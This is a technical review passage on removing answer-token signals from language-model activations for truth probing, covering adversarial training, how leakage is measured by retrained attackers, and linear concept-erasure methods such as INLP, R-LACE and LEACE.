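Another weakness of gradient reversal is that it produces the smallest gradients on the examples where the token is most obvious to the adversary. Let $p$ be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct token. For a linear adversary with a logistic output, the gradient that reaches $z$ is the adversary's weight vector multiplied by $1 - p$. This factor is only 0.01 when the token is obvious and $p = 0.99$, but it is 0.5, or fifty times as large, when the adversary is undecided at $p = 0.5$.

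Easley and Farquhar (2025) raise this problem in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*. The encoder most needs to change the examples that are most typical of their class, but these produce the smallest gradients. Tzeng and colleagues had earlier described a version that occurs at the start of training, when the adversary quickly becomes accurate and the encoder's gradient vanishes.

Easley and Farquhar found that gradient reversal worked less well than training in phases. They first train a classifier to convergence and freeze it, then train the network that produces the representations to lower the classifier's probability for the unwanted class. They retrain the classifier before the next round. They suggest that gradient size may explain why training in phases worked better.

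That explanation is doubtful, because their loss for the second phase is the classifier's probability itself, and its gradient also becomes small when the classifier is confident. The table compares this loss with three others. Each entry is the factor that multiplies the adversary's weights, and a positive factor pushes $z$ towards making the correct token less probable.

| What the encoder's loss rewards | Factor | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.01$ |
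|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high adversary loss (gradient reversal) | $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Confidence in the wrong token (inverted labels) | $p$ | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| A low probability for the right token (phased training) | $p(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| An even 50–50 output (uniform target) | $p-\tfrac12$ | 0.49 | 0 | −0.49 |

At $p = 0.99$, phased training pushes no harder than gradient reversal. It more likely succeeds because the classifier is fully trained at the start of each round, so flipping the sign has no lasting effect.

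The table also shows why gradient reversal is prone to the flip, since its gradient is largest at $p = 0.01$, on examples that the adversary already gets confidently wrong. Inverted labels solve the problem of gradient size by giving strong gradients where the token is obvious. *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2018) reports that switching to them and alternating the updates stabilised training in some early experiments. But with only two tokens, inverted labels directly train the encoder to produce the flip by making Yes look like No.

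A uniform target avoids both faults. The push is strong when the adversary is confident, disappears when it outputs 50%, and reverses if it becomes confidently wrong. Roy and Boddeti use such an objective, maximising the entropy of the adversary's output. In their linear game, it converged while the likelihood version circled. In a small test with artificial data, a newly trained attacker also recovered less after training with the entropy objective, 63% against 70% with the likelihood version. The method still depends on a competent adversary, because one that has learned nothing also outputs 50%. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, list unequal learning speeds between the networks as a continuing weakness of existing methods.

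### Frozen activations or a fine-tuned model

So far the encoder has been a separate network that takes activations $h$ as input. The language model stays frozen, and the gradient stops at $h$. Since the encoder's output $z$ is a fixed function of $h$, the encoder can discard or rearrange the information in $h$, but it cannot add information about truth. Zhao and colleagues state the general inequality, which here is $H(y \mid h) \le H(y \mid z)$.

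Rearranging the information in an activation can make a truth probe succeed even if the language model never computed whether the text was true. In the earlier example, the activation holds only the correct answer and the answer token, each coded as +1 or −1, and a linear probe cannot rank balanced pairs from it. A nonlinear encoder can multiply the two numbers, output the product, and drop both originals. The product is +1 exactly when the text is true, and on balanced data it is independent of the token. The adversary's accuracy then falls to chance and the truth probe becomes perfect, but it was the encoder that computed whether the text was true, because the truth labels trained it to.

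Testing on new subjects wouldn't expose this, because the multiplication works for any subject. The result would still be evidence that the model encodes the correct answer, but not that it represents the text as true. Putting a deep encoder in front of a linear probe therefore defeats the purpose of keeping the probe linear. A linear encoder doesn't have this problem, which is one reason to use only linear projections in adversarial training.

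The alternative is to let the gradient continue into the language model and fine-tune its weights, so that the model's own layers become the encoder. This is closer to what Ganin and colleagues did. They learned the features together with the classifier, whereas much earlier work on domain adaptation had kept the features fixed. That made sense because they wanted a network that classified well, and it didn't matter what an earlier version of that network had represented.

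Fine-tuning the model matters a great deal for a truth probe because the original activations no longer limit what the probe can detect, and training on truth labels can teach the model distinctions it did not make before. It can also change the model's answers. A high probe score then describes the fine-tuned model and might be a product of the fine-tuning itself. To learn about the original model, a researcher would have to show that its activations already carried the same information, which requires a probe on frozen activations.

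## Is the signal gone when the adversary falls to chance?

An adversary that does no better than guessing is weak evidence that the signal has been removed. The standard demonstration is Elazar and Goldberg's experiments on tweets. Their adversary predicted the race of a tweet's author with 49.0% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They then froze the encoder and trained an attacker with the same architecture on the same data, and it reached 56.0%.

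### The tweet experiments

The encoder was an LSTM, a network that processes text word by word and updates a vector (here, 300 numbers) after each word. The final vector went to two small neural networks, a task classifier and an adversary. One task was to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, which served as a measure of sentiment, and another was to predict whether it had mentioned another user. Elazar and Goldberg had deleted the emojis and mentions from the text beforehand.

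The signals to remove were the race, gender and age of each tweet's author. The race label actually marks dialect, African-American or Standard American English, which an earlier project had inferred from the author's location and words. The training sets had at least 160,000 tweets and the held-out sets had 10,000. Both were balanced, so the author label could not help with the task, and always guessing the same value scored 50% on either label.

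| Task | Author label | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

The adversary finished at around 50% accuracy in all four cases, so its accuracy couldn't show how much signal it had removed, which varied a lot. On the sentiment task, the attacker's margin above chance for race fell by more than half, from 14.5 points to 6. For gender, it fell only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

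The attacker's task was fairly hard because it trained on the same tweets that the encoder had used to learn to remove race information. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker's accuracy for race on the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%.

Elazar and Goldberg found the signal even in the encoder's representations of its own training tweets, so overfitting alone can't explain why it survived in new ones. They trained attackers on 90% of those training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers scored between 58.1% and 64.3%, but would have scored 50% if the encoder had removed the signal.

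To locate the signal, the researchers also combined the word vectors of a leaky encoder with the LSTM of a well-cleaned one, and vice versa. The leaky LSTM with clean word vectors gave 67.8%, and the clean LSTM with leaky word vectors gave 59.3%, so most of the leak came from how the network combined words. The word vectors contributed too, probably through rare words. Words in the tweets that at least nine of ten attackers labelled correctly were significantly rarer than words in tweets where the attackers disagreed, and a rare word gets few updates during training. The rare-word explanation doesn't apply to answer tokens, because Yes and No are among the most frequent words in such a dataset.

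### Attempted repairs

An adversary can fail because it is too small, because the encoder's loss gives it too little weight, or because the encoder changes faster than the adversary can adapt. Elazar and Goldberg tried to fix all three problems.

They widened the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 and kept the attacker's at 300. For race on the sentiment task, every wider adversary did slightly worse than the original, and attackers scored 56.2% to 58.1%. For gender, the widest adversary helped most, lowering the attacker's score from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, the attacker scored 54.3% with a 500-unit adversary but 60.2% with a 5,000-unit one, higher than with no adversary.

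Raising the weight $\lambda$ was no more reliable. At $\lambda = 3$ the attacker recovered race with 60.2% accuracy, and at $\lambda = 5$ the sentiment classifier never got past 50%. The score for age did come closest to 50% at $\lambda = 5$, where it was 53.2%, but task accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the standard adversary.

The most consistent improvement came from training several adversaries at once, each from different random weights, so that they might detect different traces of the signal. Five adversaries reduced recovery of race to 54.8%, of gender to 54.1% and of age to 55.7%. But two adversaries did worse on race than one (57.4%), and with ten the model failed to learn the main task. Combining the remedies didn't help further. Some of these differences may just be variation between training runs, since the results show so little pattern across settings.

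They also restarted the adversary from new weights every few epochs, but this did not improve on the other methods. The encoder can fool an out-of-date adversary by flipping the signal's sign, and a restart should cancel that gain. Either flipping was not the main problem in these experiments or the restarted adversary soon became out of date again.

### Does the leak carry over to new data?

A year later, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, re-examined the result in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They asked whether the attackers had learned general differences in how men and women, or younger and older people, write, or only a quirk of one collection of tweets. They repeated the gender and age experiments, but tested on authors who did not appear in the training data. Then they applied the same attackers, without retraining, to text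 from other sources.

| Attacker tested on | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter dataset | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
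| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

Outside the original sample, most of the attacker's scores are close to 50%. The main exception is age on blogs, at 55.1%, where the attacker did better on the adversarially trained encoder than on the ordinary one. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leak consisted of correlations specific to the original sample, which would not bias the model's decisions on new text. In their view, measuring leakage only within that sample can't show that the model is biased on other text.

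This narrows the 2018 claim but doesn't contradict its main point, and Barrett and colleagues call their results "orthogonal" to it. The attackers still beat chance on new authors from the same collection after adversarial training, so the adversary's failure had not shown that the signal was gone. The poor transfer doesn't show that the adversary succeeded either, since attackers on the encoder with no adversary transferred just as badly. Barrett and colleagues also left out race, which was by far the easiest label to predict from the text in 2018 (83.9%, against 67.7% for gender and 64.8% for age). Dialect seems more likely than age to leave similar traces in every sample of tweets, though nobody tested that here.

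A leak confined to one dataset is still a problem for a truth probe trained on that dataset. The probe can learn to use the leaked token, which inflates its score there and leaves it with a rule that is useless elsewhere. Testing the adversary on new examples from the same dataset shows whether the probe could have learned from the token, and testing it on a different dataset shows whether the same rule would still work.

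### Cases where almost everything leaks

The tweet attackers recovered only a little. If the two labels are equally common and an attacker's accuracy is $a$, the edited vector $z$ must contain at least

$$I(z;t) \;\ge\; 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits about the label $t$, out of a possible 1 bit. An accuracy of 56% implies only about 0.01 bits. Other experiments found far more behind an adversary that looked just as thoroughly beaten.

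Subramanian, Lample and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer*, studied a model that rewrites reviews with the opposite sentiment. An encoder turns a review into vectors, and a decoder reconstructs the text from those vectors plus a separate sentiment label. Adversarial training is supposed to remove sentiment from the vectors so that the label alone controls it. At the highest $\lambda$, the adversary's accuracy was 51.9%, but a new classifier of the same design scored 85.2%, which implies that the vectors still held at least 0.4 bits of information about sentiment. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the adversary's accuracy had already dropped from 89.5% to 57.6%, while the new classifier scored 94.5%, slightly more than the 93.8% it reached with no adversarial training. The encoder has to keep enough of the wording for the decoder to reconstruct the review, which may be why so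 much sentiment remained.

An experiment by Ravichander and colleagues suggests that a crisp signal like the answer token is no easier to remove than a diffuse one made of natural language. They built an artificial task from strings of the letters a and b, in which two strings match if they begin with the same letter. They inserted the letter c at a random position in half the strings, where it was irrelevant to the task, and trained an adversary to detect it. Like the answer token, the c has an exact label because it is either present or absent.

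| Signal to remove | Adversary | New attacker | Attacker, no adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, from tweets (sentiment task) | 49.0% | 56.0% | 64.5% |
| Sentiment, from reviews | 51.9% | 85.2% | 93.8% |
| Letter c, from strings ($\lambda = 1$) | 49.4% | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Letter c, from strings ($\lambda = 5$) | 38.9% | 96.9% | 90.3% |

Task accuracy stayed at or near 100% throughout, so the encoder didn't need the c. No value of $\lambda$ tested removed it. The attacker did better at every value than it had without adversarial training, and at $\lambda = 1.5$ it made no errors. The last row of the table suggests why. The adversary's 38.9% accuracy is too low for the signal to be absent, and is consistent with the signal's sign having been flipped. The encoder has to represent the c clearly to make an adversary confidently wrong about it, so adversarial training may well have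 led it to do so.

In another version of the task, they inserted the c only into the first string of a pair, and only if that string began with a. Adversarial training worked better there, reducing the attacker's accuracy from 93.6% to 62.3% at $\lambda = 0.5$. The adversary's accuracy was 70.4%, but always answering "no c" would have scored 74.3%, because only about a quarter of the strings contained one. Compared with that constant guess, the adversary's accuracy doesn't show that training failed to hide the c.

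The same pattern appears outside text. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to identify other attributes of the samples. A logistic regression fitted afterwards still recovered considerable information about those attributes. Stronger adversarial training reduced the amount recovered in most cases, but not steadily.

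### A language model with attackers close to chance

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tried to stop a modern language model's activations on clinical notes from revealing the patient's race as recorded by the hospital. Of these experiments, theirs is the closest to truth probing and apparently the most successful. Hospitals that use such a model to summarise notes might store its activations for monitoring, where people without access to the notes could analyse them.

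SurfaceLoRA fine-tunes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write the summaries. It freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to the attention layers. The combined model is the encoder. A linear adversary learns to predict race from the final-layer activation at the last prompt token, and gradient reversal trains the added matrices to hide race from it.

Liu and colleagues then trained two separate attackers on 20,000 frozen activations, a logistic regression and a neural network with a hidden layer of 128 units. They tested both on 2,500 examples from other patients, split evenly among five groups, so chance is 0.20. The logistic regression scored 0.203 (95% confidence interval 0.188 to 0.219) and the neural network 0.206 (0.191 to 0.222). Both intervals include chance. The summaries were almost as good as those of a model fine-tuned without an adversary.

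There was little signal to remove, although this result is consistent with successful removal. After fine-tuning with no adversarial pressure, the attackers scored only 0.230 and 0.219. The neural network's drop from 0.219 to 0.206 is about one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent, so it could easily be noise.

The good result also depends on when training stops. The scores of 0.203 and 0.206 come from step 1,200. By step 2,000 of the same run, the attackers' scores had risen back to 0.227 and 0.228, hardly different from those in the run without adversarial pressure at the same step. Liu and colleagues chose step 1,200 by a rule they had fixed in advance. They took the checkpoint with the best summaries among those where a logistic regression scored at most 0.225 on a validation set. This procedure is sound and didn't use the test data. But the chosen checkpoint scored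 0.223 on the validation set, which was as large as the test set. Averaging that with the test score of 0.203 gives 0.213, which is 2.3 standard errors above chance, so the near-chance test score was probably somewhat lucky.

The cleaning was also local. It extended to the layer below at the same token, but a linear attacker could still identify race from the average of the activations over all prompt tokens, with an accuracy of about 0.32. Liu and colleagues then applied a stronger adversary directly to that average, but even at the best checkpoint the attacker's accuracy was 0.308. When they tried to hide recorded gender at the last token, the attacker's accuracy there fell only from 0.769 to 0.700 (chance is 0.50), and it could still identify gender from the average with an accuracy of 0.995.

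Cleaning the last token's activations does not remove surface signals from other tokens. If a researcher later switches a truth probe from the last token to activations averaged across tokens, which some probes use, the adversary's result for the last token no longer applies.

### Designing the attacker

An adversary that recovers the signal proves it is still there, but, as Subramanian and colleagues point out, one that falls to chance may only have been too weak or badly trained. The check therefore has to be designed so that the adversary's failure is evidence that the signal is gone.

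The attacker needs new random weights and a frozen encoder. The old adversary would start from the state that the encoder has just learned to defeat, and it might not recover in the time allowed. Training several attackers is worthwhile because a single one can get stuck. Barrett and colleagues trained ten on random halves of their data, and after adversarial training these averaged 5.3 points above chance for age and 3.7 for gender. The encoder has to be the exact version that the truth probe will use, because SurfaceLoRA's leakage changed so much in 800 steps.

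The attacker also needs to be trained on data that the encoder never trained on, and tested on data that neither has seen. Ravichander and colleagues kept all three sets of strings separate. A random split is often not enough, because an attacker that learns to recognise a person could recall that person's label. Barrett and colleagues therefore split their data by author, and Liu and colleagues split theirs by patient. Contrast pairs should likewise be split by question.

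The attackers should include at least one linear and one nonlinear classifier, because a linear attacker misses a token that is encoded only as the product of two numbers. At a minimum, they should include the same kind of classifier as the truth probe, because the probe could use any signal that such an attacker finds. A more powerful attacker does not always find more signal. On one version of the averaged activations, Liu and colleagues' neural network scored 0.270, while logistic regression scored 0.322. Ravichander and colleagues also found that larger classifiers did not reliably extract more.

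A researcher who tries many attackers and reports only the best may appear to find signal where none remains. If the signal is completely gone and 20 attackers each guess independently on 200 balanced examples, the best will score 56.6% on average. The researcher can avoid this by picking the attacker on validation data and running only that one on the test set.

Two controls help to interpret the result. The first trains the attacker on the unedited activations. If the signal is a final Yes or No, the attacker should score close to 100%, and if it doesn't, its failure on the edited activations isn't evidence that the signal is gone. The second uses random labels. Barrett and colleagues tested their attackers on tweets with shuffled gender and age labels and got scores between 49.5% and 50.3%. A stricter version also shuffles the training labels and trains a new attacker each time, which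 gives the range of scores the whole procedure produces when there is no signal. Any score above 50% that persists under shuffling points to a mistake in the set-up, such as duplicate texts in the training and test sets.

The attacker should also run on the true texts and the false texts separately, because a token that is unrecoverable overall can still be recoverable within each group.

### How many examples the check needs

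If an attacker guesses at random on $n$ balanced and independent test examples, its accuracy varies around 50% with a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With Elazar and Goldberg's 10,000 tweets, the standard error of accuracy at chance is half a percentage point. Their 56.0% accuracy is 12 standard errors above chance, and the 54.8% that remained after training with five adversaries is nearly 10 above. With 200 examples, 56% would be only about 1.7 standard errors above chance.

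| Test examples | Standard error | Score 2 standard errors above chance | Where 56% falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.5 points | 57.1% | 1.7 standard errors |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 53.2% | 3.8 standard errors |
| 2,500 | 1.0 points | 52.0% | 6 standard errors |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 51.0% | 12 standard errors |

A set of 100 yes-or-no questions gives 200 texts. If an attacker scores 56% on these texts after the answer token is removed, the result is not statistically significant, but a test this small would usually miss a leak of the size found in the tweets. The test set needs about 540 examples to have an 80% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 56% at the usual 5% significance level. With fewer, it is better to report the confidence interval, which for 56% on 200 examples runs from about 49% to 63%.

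The number of training examples also limits what the attacker can learn. In Barrett and colleagues' experiments with no adversary, attackers recovered age with an average accuracy of 64.5% when trained on half the tweets and 67.9% when trained on all of them. An attacker trained on a few hundred activations of 4,096 numbers each may well miss a signal that it would find with 20,000 activations.

The formula assumes that the test examples are independent, but they often aren't. In Barrett and colleagues' results, the gender attacker scored 52.6% on 49,600 tweets by 100 new authors. That is more than 11 standard errors above chance by the formula, yet they do not mark it as significant. With only 100 people behind the tweets, a few authors with a consistent style could account for the whole excess. To address this problem, Liu and colleagues computed their confidence intervals by resampling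 patients instead of individual notes. This made almost no difference in their data, but it could make a large difference with 500 tweets per author.

Contrast pairs can also make accuracy vary less than the formula predicts. If removal is perfect and the two halves of a pair end up with identical activations, the attacker gives both the same answer, and one of the two is right. Its accuracy is then exactly 50%, with no random variation. Resampling whole questions gives a suitable interval in either case.

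### Scores below 50%

An attacker that does worse than chance has also found the signal. Reversing all its answers turns an accuracy of $a$ into $1-a$, so 43% is as informative as 57%. The attacker's accuracy fell below chance in two of Elazar and Goldberg's configurations, to 42.8% for gender with $\lambda = 2$ and 43.7% for age with $\lambda = 3$. On 10,000 tweets, 42.8% is 14 standard errors from chance, and the gender leak was larger than in most of their other settings. Someone looking for the lowest accuracy would mistake these two configurations for the best results.

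A newly trained attacker can score below 50% if the relation it learned in training is reversed in the test data. That could happen if the encoder processes its training texts differently from new ones. Whatever the cause, a truth probe could make the same error, and its scores on new data would then shift with the token in the wrong direction.

The natural measure of leakage is therefore the distance from chance in either direction, which Liu and colleagues report. A distance can't be negative, so it averages more than zero even when nothing leaks. With 2,500 examples and five equally common groups, guessing gives an average distance of 0.006. Their neural network scored 0.206, which is also 0.006 from the chance level of 0.2, so that score alone isn't evidence of a leak.

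A faulty split can also push a score below 50% when the signal is gone. Suppose removal is perfect, so the two activations in a contrast pair are identical, and the researcher puts the Yes half in the training set and the No half in the test set. An attacker that has memorised the training example predicts Yes for the test example and is wrong. If every pair is split this way, the attacker scores 0%, and reversing its predictions would give a perfect score even though the activations contain nothing about the token. Keeping both halves of each pair in the same set prevents this.

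## What do linear erasure methods guarantee?

When an attacker fails to recover the erased signal, that rules out only similar classifiers. Linear erasure aims to rule out all affine predictors, which compute a weighted sum of the activation's numbers and add a constant. Researchers can prove that removal is complete for this family. They reached this result through three methods: INLP in 2020, R-LACE in 2022 and LEACE in 2023. Each method computes an edit from a set of activations and their token labels, without retraining the language model, and researchers can then apply the edit to new activations.

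### INLP: remove a direction, refit, repeat

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier with weights $w$ to predict the token from the activations.
2. Replace each activation $h$ with $h - \frac{w\cdot h}{w\cdot w}\,w$, which removes its component along $w$. The classifier now gives every text the same score.
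3. Fit a new classifier to the edited activations and return to step 2, unless the new classifier does no better than always guessing the commoner token.

Each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the edits combine into a single projection matrix. With a binary label, each round removes one dimension.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on GloVe, a set of word vectors. A linear classifier at first told 7,500 male-associated words from 7,500 female-associated ones with 100% accuracy, but after 35 rounds of erasure its accuracy was 49.3%.

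An example shows why one round is rarely enough. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and half the texts end in Yes and half in No. The mean activation is $(1,0)$ for Yes and $(-1,0)$ for No. The noise around these means is Gaussian, with variance 1 in each coordinate and a covariance of 0.5 between them. The second coordinate alone carries no information about the token, but it predicts part of the noise in the first. The best linear classifier therefore scores $x_1 - 0.5x_2$, which gives 88% accuracy, compared with 84% for $x_1$ alone.

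INLP therefore removes the direction $(1,-0.5)$. But the class means differ along $(1,0)$, so part of the difference remains, and a new linear classifier scores 65%. A second round removes the remaining difference, but because there were only two dimensions, it also removes all other information, including anything $x_2$ carried about truth.

### R-LACE: a game against a projection

R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure) looks for the best projection directly. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set up a minimax game between a linear classifier with weights $w$ and a projection matrix $P$ that may remove only $k$ dimensions:

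$$\min_{w}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_n \ell\big(t_n,\; w\cdot P h_n\big)$$

Here $t_n$ is the token in text $n$, and $\ell$ is the classifier's loss. Gradient reversal uses the same game, except that here the encoder can only apply a projection.

The set of projection matrices is hard to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. This set consists of the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The algorithm repeatedly takes a gradient step on the classifier to lower its loss, takes a gradient step on $P$ to raise that loss, and moves $P$ back into the allowed set.

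R-LACE is a practical procedure with no general guarantee of finding the best projection, so its output needs checking with a new classifier. Ravfogel and colleagues describe its relaxed game as convex–concave, which would make it fairly easy to solve, but that doesn't seem right for logistic regression. With the classifier fixed, the loss is convex in $P$, while the maximising side of a convex–concave game needs it to be concave.

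Linear erasure works well in practice. One experiment used short biographies labelled with gender and profession. The activations came from BERT, an older language model, and were compressed to 300 dimensions.

| Edit to BERT's activations | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% |
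| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8% | 77.3% |
| Constant guess | 53.5% | 30.0% |

Removing one well-chosen direction was enough to stop a linear classifier from detecting gender. INLP had to remove about 100, which lowered accuracy on profession by seven points. The same comparison included versions of BERT fine-tuned with gradient reversal. Their adversaries predicted gender at close to chance by the end of training, but new classifiers recovered it with over 99% accuracy.

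For least-squares regression, Ravfogel and colleagues derive the exact best direction to remove, which is the covariance between the activations and the label, $X^\top t$, where the rows of $X$ are the centred activations. INLP instead starts with the regression weights, $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top t$. The extra factor adjusts for correlations between coordinates, which improves prediction but turns the direction away from the one that needs removing, as in the two-coordinate example.

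*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests an even simpler edit, which projects out the difference between the two class means. On gendered word vectors, this single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

### Why equal means are enough

*LEACE* (2023) explains these results by proving that activations are linearly guarded exactly when every class has the same mean activation. Linear guardedness means that no affine predictor of the label beats a constant guess under any convex loss. An equivalent condition is that every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

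One half of the proof assumes that the Yes texts and the No texts have the same mean activation. Because the loss is convex, any affine predictor's average loss on the Yes texts is at least the loss at its average output, by Jensen's inequality. Because the predictor is affine, its average output is its output at the mean activation. The same reasoning applies to the No texts, and the shared mean gives the same average output. A constant predictor that always gives this output therefore does at least as well as the original predictor.

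For the other half, suppose that no affine predictor beats a constant guess. This must hold for logistic regression in particular. Code Yes as $t=1$ and No as $t=0$, and let $p$ be the share of texts that end in Yes. The best constant guess is $p$. If it can't be improved, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero there:

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-t)\,h] \;=\; p\,\big(\mathbb{E}[h]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid \text{Yes}]\big) \;=\; 0.$$

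The Yes and No means therefore both equal the overall mean. The left-hand side is also the negative of the covariance between $h$ and $t$, which proves the remaining equivalence.

INLP has finished when an unpenalised logistic regression, fitted to convergence, can't improve on the constant guess. By the theorem, the means are then equal and no other affine predictor can improve on that guess either. If the researcher stops earlier, INLP has only disabled the classifiers it has already found.

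### LEACE: the smallest edit that works

An affine edit replaces $h$ with $Ph + b$, which multiplies the covariance between $h$ and the label by $P$. The edit therefore achieves linear guardedness exactly when $P$ maps that covariance to zero. For a two-valued token, the covariance is a single vector, $p(1-p)\,\delta$, where $\delta$ is the Yes mean minus the No mean, so any $P$ that maps $\delta$ to zero is enough. For the answer letters A to D, the edit has to remove at most three directions.

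Projecting out $\delta$ qualifies, and so does a related method called spectral attribute removal (SAL), as *LEACE* proves. But many other matrices also send $\delta$ to zero. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) chooses the one that changes the activations least, measured by the mean squared distance between old and new. Its formula is

$$r(h) = h - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(h-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation and $W$ is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlations. LEACE subtracts the mean and whitens the result. The matrix $\Pi$ then picks out the part that lies along the whitened covariance with the label. $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts what comes out from the original activation. There is nothing to train. On BERT, LEACE ran about 100 times faster than R-LACE.

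For a two-valued token, and if the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the activations is invertible, the formula reduces to

$$r(h) = h - \frac{w\cdot(h-\mu)}{w\cdot\delta}\,\delta, \qquad w = \Sigma^{-1}\delta.$$

The vector $w$ points in the direction of the best least-squares classifier. INLP's first round measures each activation along a classifier's direction and subtracts along that same direction. Plain projection uses $\delta$ for both steps. LEACE measures along $w$ and subtracts along $\delta$.

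In the two-coordinate example, $w$ is proportional to $(1,-0.5)$ and $\delta$ to $(1,0)$. LEACE therefore subtracts $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ from the first coordinate, which leaves $0.5x_2$, the part of $x_1$ that $x_2$ predicts. The table also includes oracle LEACE, a variant that uses each text's own label ($t=\pm1$ here).

| Edit | $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes | Mean squared change | Accuracy of a new linear classifier |
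|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(x_1,\;x_2)$ | 0 | 88% |
| INLP, one round | $(0.2x_1+0.4x_2,\;\;0.4x_1+0.8x_2)$ | 1.4 | 65% |
| INLP, two rounds | $(0,\;0)$ | 3 | 50% |
| Plain projection | $(0,\;x_2)$ | 2 | 50% |
| LEACE | $(0.5x_2,\;x_2)$ | 1.75 | 50% |
| Oracle LEACE | $(x_1-t,\;x_2)$ | 1 | 50% |

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov et al., 2026) proves that plain projection and LEACE are equivalent when the activations have zero mean, unit variances and no correlations. Here, the correlated noise and the larger variance along $x_1$ each violate those conditions.

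Two linear edits that send the same directions to zero keep exactly the same information, because each output can be computed from the other. For example, $(0.5x_2, x_2)$ and $(0, x_2)$ both contain $x_2$ and nothing else. LEACE therefore preserves no more information than plain projection, even though it makes a smaller edit, so an unpenalised linear truth probe trained after LEACE will perform exactly as well as one trained after plain projection. The choice matters if the probe has a penalty on large weights, or if the researcher applies an existing probe without retraining it.

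The size of the edit matters most when the edited activations go back into the language model, whose weights are fixed. *LEACE* tests this by erasing part-of-speech information (whether a word is a noun, a verb and so on) at every layer. It starts from the first layer because each edit changes the activations in later ones. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 bits per byte of text to 1.73 with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random directions had no measurable effect. INLP would be hard to use here. In a separate test on a single layer of BERT with 18 parts of speech, 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions and still left the labels partly predictable, whereas LEACE removed 17.

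Neither edit takes truth into account, so either can remove information about truth that lies along $\delta$. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) uses the remaining freedom in choosing $P$ to preserve information about a task label while keeping linear guardedness.

### Oracle LEACE and its side effect

Plain LEACE applies one fixed function to every activation. If the token label is available for each text, a smaller edit is possible. A blog post by EleutherAI, a research group whose members co-wrote the LEACE paper, derives it:

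$$h' = h + (p-t)\,\delta, \qquad t=1 \text{ for Yes},\; 0 \text{ for No}.$$

This method subtracts from each activation the mean of its token group and adds back the overall mean. It needs no whitening and doesn't have to remove any dimensions. In the two-coordinate example, it keeps both coordinates, and the mean squared change is 1. The method needs to know each activation's label, which for answer tokens can be read from the text.

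Oracle LEACE's edit depends on the token, so it can add information about the token to the activation. Suppose an activation is a single number, which is 1 for 60% of Yes texts and 40% of No texts, and 0 for the rest. With balanced tokens, the best guess of the token from this number is right 60% of the time. The group means are 0.6 and 0.4, so oracle LEACE subtracts 0.1 from every Yes activation and adds 0.1 to every No activation. Both means are now 0.5, as linear guardedness requires. The Yes texts now have the values −0.1 and 0.9, and the No texts have 0.1 and 1.1, so a lookup table can recover the token every time.

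In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on data edited by oracle LEACE often predicted the erased label better than networks trained on the original data. In its post, EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data and recommends plain LEACE instead. Plain LEACE can't add information about the token, because its output is a fixed function of the activation. In the one-number example, it would replace every value with 0.5.

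A linear truth probe is compatible with oracle LEACE in principle, because the probe can't use a code like this to lower its loss. But if a researcher later replaces the linear probe with a neural network, the erased activations may give the network an easier shortcut than the original activations did.

### A guarantee about loss, not accuracy

Linear guardedness concerns convex losses, such as the cross-entropy used to train a logistic regression. Accuracy and AUROC are not convex losses, and a linear probe can still score above chance on either when the classes have equal mean activations.

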